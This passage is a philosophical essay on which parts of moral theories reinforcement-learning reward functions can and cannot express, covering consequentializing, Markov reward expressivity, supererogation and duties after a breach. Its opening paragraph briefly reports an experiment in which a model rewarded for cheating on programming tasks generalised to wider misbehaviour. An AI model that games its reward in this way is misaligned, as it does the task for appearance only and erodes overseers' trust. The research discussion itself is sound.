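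The disposition that training strengthens may depend on more than the reward. A parent who punishes a boy for hitting his sister usually also tells him that it hurts her. Without that explanation, he might just learn to hit her when nobody is looking. Anthropic's programming experiment suggests that explanations can matter for machines too. Telling the model that cheating was allowed stopped most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model kept earning rewards for cheating.

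## Which parts of moral theories can a reward function not express?

An agent can act on a moral theory only if a designer can write that theory as a number to maximise, even if the agent always finds the policy with the highest return. Philosophers have long debated a similar question, which is whether other moral theories can be rewritten as consequentialist ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry describes a method that treats whatever makes an act wrong under the rival theory as something that makes the act's outcome rank lower. If breaking promises is wrong, for example, outcomes that contain a broken promise rank lower. The new theory then gives the same verdicts as the old one but explains them differently.

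A norm-based reward does something similar to consequentialising, because the deontological agent's penalty of 5 turns a forbidden act into a bad result. The limits of consequentialising are therefore a good guide to the limits of reward functions. Some philosophers consequentialise for a practical reason, as an engineer would. Seth Lazar does it to apply decision theory, which requires numbers, to duties when people lack information.

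### Brown's three limits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues against the claim, made by some philosophers, that this method works for every moral theory. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds on which the right acts in every choice are those whose outcomes rank highest. He places no limit on what can make a world rank higher, but he proves that a theory must still meet three conditions to qualify.

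The first is agent neutrality, which means that what is right does not depend on who is choosing. Many theories of rights fail this condition. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe may not break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from each breaking one, although two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentialists usually reply that each person ranks outcomes separately, and that Abe ranks his own breach lowest. Brown objects that there is then no single good for everyone to maximise. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes this, and the philosopher Douglas Portmore argues that such restrictions fit a consequentialist framework better than one of side-constraints. Reward designers can leave this dispute aside because each agent has its own reward function. The deontological agent, for instance, is penalised only for its own breaches.

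The second condition is that at least one available act is always right. Theories with absolute prohibitions can fail it. If you have promised to be in two places at once, both choices may be wrong. A reward function can penalise both, but the agent will still treat the higher-scoring one as optimal, or either if they tie. One proposal for representing such dilemmas is a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option ranks below another. Ordinary numbers can't be ranked this way. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and counts this limit in consequentialism's favour.

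Brown calls the third condition dominance. If one act is right and another wrong in some choice, the second act can't be right in any other choice where the first is available. Satisficing theories, which ask only for a good enough result, fail this condition. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the highest available well-being:

| Well-being of the three options | Lowest acceptable level | Right options |
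|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

The option worth 80 is wrong in the first choice and right in the second, although the option worth 100 is available in both. Fixed scores for each outcome cannot produce this result. A designer would have to make the reward depend on the whole set of options and include that set in the agent's state.

### Breaking a rule once to avoid breaking it twice

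Giving Abe his own ranking stops him from breaking a promise in order to prevent other people from breaking theirs, but it does not settle whether he should break one promise now to avoid breaking more later. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, asks whether you may kill one person to prevent yourself from killing five. You should if your aim is to minimise your own killings, but Johnson rejects that view and argues that constraints are relative to the time of acting as well as to the agent.

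An agent that maximises its return has exactly the aim that Johnson rejects, because the return adds up penalties over time. Suppose a robot has promised to help three people. If it keeps its promise to the first, it will be unable to keep the other two, which both fall due k steps later. With a penalty of 5 for each broken promise and γ = 0.9, breaking the first promise costs 5 and keeping it costs 2 × 5 × 0.9^k:

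| Steps until the two later breaches | Cost of breaking the first promise | Cost of keeping it | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.00 | Break it |
| 6 | 5 | 5.31 | Break it |
| 7 | 5 | 4.78 | Keep it |

The robot therefore breaks one promise to avoid breaking two up to six steps later. To avoid breaking five, it would do so up to 15 steps ahead. A larger penalty per breach makes no difference, because it raises the immediate and later penalties in proportion. Many people would accept this trade for promises but not for killing, yet the calculation is the same for both.

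Lowering the discount factor γ helps. With γ = 0, the robot ignores all later breaches, so it never commits one breach now to prevent others later, which is close to Johnson's time-relative view. But it would also promise to be in three places tomorrow, since the broken promises come later. People who take their duties seriously try to avoid such situations. Lowering γ therefore reduces both the trades that a strict prohibition rules out and the foresight that a designer wants.

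The designer could instead waive the penalty for any breach that the agent cannot avoid when the time comes. The robot would then keep the first promise, because doing so would incur no penalty. But overpromising would also incur no penalty unless the designer added a rule against it.

### Tasks that depend on the past

Standard reinforcement learning uses Markov reward functions, which depend on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state, but not on the earlier history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such function can express certain tasks. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all others.

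A question of fairness has the same structure. Suppose a charity robot gives out one food parcel in the morning and one in the evening, and Ann and Ben are equally hungry. It is fair for each to get one parcel, in either order. The state records only the time of day.

For "Ann, then Ben" to beat "Ann, then Ann", the evening reward must be higher for giving to Ben. For "Ben, then Ann" to beat "Ben, then Ben", the evening reward must be higher for giving to Ann. No reward can meet both conditions, so the designer can make one fair order the best policy but can't make both fair orders better than the unfair alternatives.

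Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are by sampling random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sampled tasks had no Markov reward that could express them. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different. Moral rules that leave people many ways to comply may therefore be especially hard to express, though the researchers warn that their trends may not hold in other environments.

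Abel and colleagues designed an efficient algorithm that finds a reward function that expresses a given task in a known environment, or reports that none exists. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

Another of their examples formalises the problem of the honest shopkeeper. If two policies differ only in a situation the agent never reaches, no reward function can favour one over the other.

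### Getting the order right, not just the winner

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard, under which a reward must rank all policies correctly, including the flawed ones. They use this standard because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so it matters how the reward ranks the others.

They first consider tasks with several objectives and prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several returns only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. This rules out strict priorities, maximin and minimum thresholds, except in trivial cases. One of their examples is to raise the first return to a set level and then maximise the second. A duty to do a certain amount for others before pursuing your own projects has this form.

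This is compatible with Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues' proof that weights can reproduce any order of values in a finite environment, because the proof concerns only the best policy. In their earlier garbage example, a weight of 0.3 on norms correctly ranks the norm-keeping policy (2.27 points) above the garbage-throwing policy (4.67 − 3 = 1.67 points). If norms come first, a clumsy policy that harms nobody but earns 0 for the task should also rank above throwing garbage, yet the weighted sum puts it 1.67 points lower. An agent that has not discovered the best policy would therefore learn to throw garbage.

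A weight of 0.5 corrects this, but an otherwise competent agent that throws garbage in one run out of 1,000 still scores about 2.27, far above the clumsy one. The weight would have to exceed 227 to reverse their order, and a rarer breach would require a larger weight. Here the weighted sum arguably gives the more sensible answer, because few people would choose a useless robot over a good one to avoid such a small risk of a minor harm.

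The next kind of task involves caution about risk. Suppose a rescuer can either save five people for certain or take an even chance of saving 11 or nobody. The gamble saves more people on average (5.5), but a cautious designer might prefer the sure rescue. Economists often represent caution with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root of the number saved. The sure rescue then scores √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble scores half of √11, or about 1.66.

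However, the agent receives its reward step by step, so if it rescues people one at a time, each rescue earns √1 = 1. Without discounting, the totals are again 5 and 5.5, and the agent gambles. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general for discount factors of at least 0.5. If a new Markov reward ranks all possible histories in the same order as the old one, its return can differ from the old return only by rescaling and shifting.

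Finally, they discuss modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. In political philosophy, Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. A care robot that can lock a resident in at any moment raises the same concern, even if it never does.

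A designer can express a modal task with an ordinary reward in any one known environment, for instance by penalising every state from which the agent can't return. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward expresses it in every environment. The care robot's designer would need a new list of forbidden states for each building.

### Good deeds that nobody has to do

Some acts are good but not required. Philosophers call them supererogatory. Szabo and Modgil's example is jumping into a stormy sea to save a drowning person. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for jumping in, 5 for calling the coastguard and −10 for walking away. The agent will always jump, as if it were a duty. If jumping in and calling the coastguard both earn 5, the agent may do either, but the reward no longer marks jumping in as better. A single scale can rank the three acts, but it does not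 show which are required and which are good but optional.

The 2021 design of Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar has this problem even though it rewards praiseworthy acts separately. The agent always uses the bin when the weight on moral reward is above 0.7 and never uses it when the weight is lower. This good deed is optional only when the weight is exactly 0.7.

Consequentialists have tried to accommodate options by using two rankings. Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism permits an act unless an alternative is better both for everyone together and for everyone except the agent. Suppose you have a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and you have one aspirin. Taking it yourself relieves more pain overall, but giving it away does more for others, so you may do either.

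This theory allows self-sacrifice but does not let you favour yourself at a greater cost to others. A variant called Schefflerian utilitarianism does, by counting the agent's own welfare ten times in the first ranking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator would get these scores:

| Move | Ten times own payoff + other's payoff | Other's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 33 | 3 |
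| Defect | 41 | 1 |

Neither move comes first in both rankings, so cooperating is good but optional. Any multiplier above 2 gives the same result. The encyclopedia acknowledges that a multiplier of ten seems arbitrary.

An agent's obligations can also depend on its other options. In Szabo and Modgil's example, based on an experiment about self-driving cars, a third option harms the passenger less severely but may do more harm overall. Once this option is available, the choice a utilitarian would prefer is still good but no longer strictly required.

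It is less clear why a machine should have such options. People may morally refuse heroic sacrifices partly because they have their own lives to lead, whereas a rescue robot risks only hardware. The case for giving a machine these options is stronger when the sacrifice would fall on its owner or passenger. A language model that gives moral advice also needs to distinguish heroism from duty, so that it doesn't tell people they are obliged to jump into a stormy sea.

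### Duties that begin with a breach

Some duties apply only after something has gone wrong. If you break a promise, you may owe an apology even if you were right to break it, as in Knoks and Slavkovik's case of missing a dinner to save a drowning child. In *Duty and Deontology*, Barbara Herman questions the related view of duties as "one and done", on which a person who chooses correctly has nothing more to do until the next choice.

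Rewarding an agent for apologising can teach it to break promises so that it can apologise for them. If breaking a promise gives a reward of −5 and apologising on the next step gives 6, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the two together give −5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.4, so the agent gains by doing both.

A safer design records in the state that an apology is due and takes away 1 point for every step until the agent makes it. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never apologised would lose 10 points, discounted to the moment the apology falls due, so it apologises if doing so would lose it fewer points than that. The designer can also make an apology due after a justified breach, such as missing dinner to save the child, without penalising the breach itself.

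Rewards are well suited to one difficulty with such duties. In a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, a man ought to go and help his neighbours and ought to tell them he is coming. If he isn't going, he ought not to tell them that he is. A reward function can give 0 for going and telling, −1 for going without telling, −5 for staying at home and saying nothing, and −6 for staying at home after announcing a visit. These values make going and telling the best option, and they also show that if he stays at home, he should say nothing. A rule that only requires him to go gives no guidance once he has decided to stay.

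The reward still leaves out the idea that apologising for a broken promise does not make breaking it acceptable. If an agent loses 5 points for breaking a promise and 2 for apologising one step later, the total penalty with a discount factor of 0.9 is 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 points. An agent that can gain 7 points by breaking its promise will therefore break it and apologise.

### One kind of reason, or many

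Knoks and Slavkovik approach rewards from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what normative judgments have in common. They point out that goodness comes in degrees, but an act is either right or wrong. Rewards also come in degrees, so they interpret a reward as measuring how good an act is or how strong the reasons for it are. On their account, the right policy is the one with the highest moral return, and the right acts are those that are part of it. An act can therefore be right even if it earns a poor reward.

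This matters because trained agents often fall slightly short of the best policy. With γ = 0.99, a kind agent that betrays its partner once still gets 99% of the highest return, so we can't tell from a high return whether an agent has done something wrong.

Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single reward can represent only one kind of moral reason. They also point out that a reason's importance varies with the situation. Keeping a promise to meet a friend matters less than saving a drowning child, but a promise may sometimes matter more than someone else's welfare. They use these two points to judge three designs.

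In "Cake or Death", which David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman published in 2016, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can ask a companion before acting. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The best policy is to ask first, then do whatever is ethical.

Knoks and Slavkovik approve of the separate moral reward because it provides a standard for judging the agent's acts right or wrong. They object that the agent learns only one of the morally optimal policies, that this policy is only incidentally moral, and that the agent has no goal besides acting morally. They also note that the example implies that killing three people could be the right act. Calling the policy only incidentally moral seems too harsh, since someone who doesn't know what is right and asks before acting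 is acting conscientiously, and the only reward in the example is a moral one.

A more serious worry is that the agent might kill simply because the designer gave the larger reward to the possibility that killing is right. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely, the wrong act earns nothing and asking carries no penalty. Asking first is then worth 2 points, killing at once 1.5 and baking at once 0.5, so the agent would kill if the companion were unavailable.

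The second design is Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man agent. Knoks and Slavkovik credit it with pursuing a goal besides morality. But the reward inferred from demonstrations of play that avoids eating ghosts gives about 0.003 points for a dot, 0.55 for winning and −0.97 for eating a ghost. Because this reward mixes success in the game with the norm against eating ghosts, they see no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral.

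The label deserves this criticism more than the behaviour does, because with suitable settings the agent almost never ate ghosts. A designer could make the reward purely moral by keeping only the ghost penalty, but Pac-Man could then earn the maximum reward by hiding in a corner.

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues' 2026 design, which gives each value its own reward and ranks the values. It allows several kinds of moral reason, but its weakness is that the ranking stays the same in every situation. They also object that the design counts achievement, the agent's success at its own task, as an ethical value and may rank it above others. They regard achievement as self-interest, so in their view the agent sometimes learns to serve its own interests instead of acting morally.

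The point about fixed rankings is convincing, but the one about achievement is less so. A car's task is to take its passenger somewhere, which matters morally if the passenger needs a hospital. Ranking the task last also allowed endless detours around a single bump in the earlier car example, and Knoks and Slavkovik's advice would require that ranking.

### What each remedy can fix

Designers can respond by putting more information in the state, keeping the reward as a vector, or forbidding some acts outright. Each remedy removes some of the limits:

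| Limit | Richer state | Vector reward | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading one breach for two | No | No | Yes, if a permitted act remains |
| Fairness over time | Yes | Yes, with a nonlinear rule | Yes, if it checks past acts |
| Caution about risk | Yes | No | Only by banning particular gambles |
| What could happen | In known environments | No | Yes, with a good model of the environment |
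| Optional good deeds | No | Yes, with a rule for what is permissible | Partly |
| Duties after a breach | Yes | No | No |
| Several kinds of reason | No | Yes | No |
| Weights that vary with context | Yes | Not with a fixed ranking | No |

Adding information to the state solves the most problems. If the evening state records who got the morning parcel, the designer can give 1 point for serving the other person. For the cautious rescuer, the state needs a running count of lives saved. The reward can then be the increase in the square root of that count, which is 1 for the first rescue, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third. Without discounting, five rescues add up to 2.24, the intended total. Singh and colleagues used the same technique for their per-episode budgets.

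Adding history to the state increases the number of possible states. If a robot delivers to two people, Ann and one other, and remembers who received each of its last ten parcels, it must distinguish 1,024 histories. Counting only Ann's parcels would reduce this to 11, but the designer has to know in advance that only the count matters.

A richer state also addresses Knoks and Slavkovik's point about context. The reward can weight helping at 100 when a life is at stake and at 1 when someone has lost an umbrella, while weighting promise-keeping at 10 throughout. But someone still has to choose these weights for every kind of situation.

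Vector rewards keep promises separate from harms, and they can represent the two rankings that make a good deed optional. But they need a rule for choosing between policies. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, a single Markov reward can't rank all policies the way a nonlinear rule does, so using such a rule requires a different learning method. Suitable methods exist for many of these rules. Vector rewards don't stop an agent from breaking one promise to prevent two other breaches, because the penalties for broken promises still add up within their own component.

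A hard constraint does stop that trade, because it blocks the first breach whatever the later consequences. It can also separate required acts from optional ones, since the designer can forbid walking away from a drowning person and use rewards only to compare the remaining acts. But an agent that maximises those rewards will still choose the most heroic act whenever that act has the highest reward.

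Constraints fail when every available act breaks a rule, which is Brown's moral dilemma. A program that blocks all forbidden acts would then leave the agent with nothing to do, so the designer has to say which breach is least bad, and that again requires a ranking. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* proposes an agent that infers its obligations from reasons and filters out acts likely to violate moral constraints. This agent weighs reasons outside the reward, but it still needs a way to settle conflicts between them.

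The last reply is that a designer needs only one good policy, not a correct ranking of all of them. Skalse and Abate accept that a reward can make any policy optimal if the policy always picks the same act in the same state. The designer can give 0 for the act the policy would choose and −1 for any other. In the three-promises example, the robot would lose 1 point for breaking the first promise and nothing for the two unavoidable breaches, so it would keep the first promise. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right act in every state, including how many promises the robot should have made.
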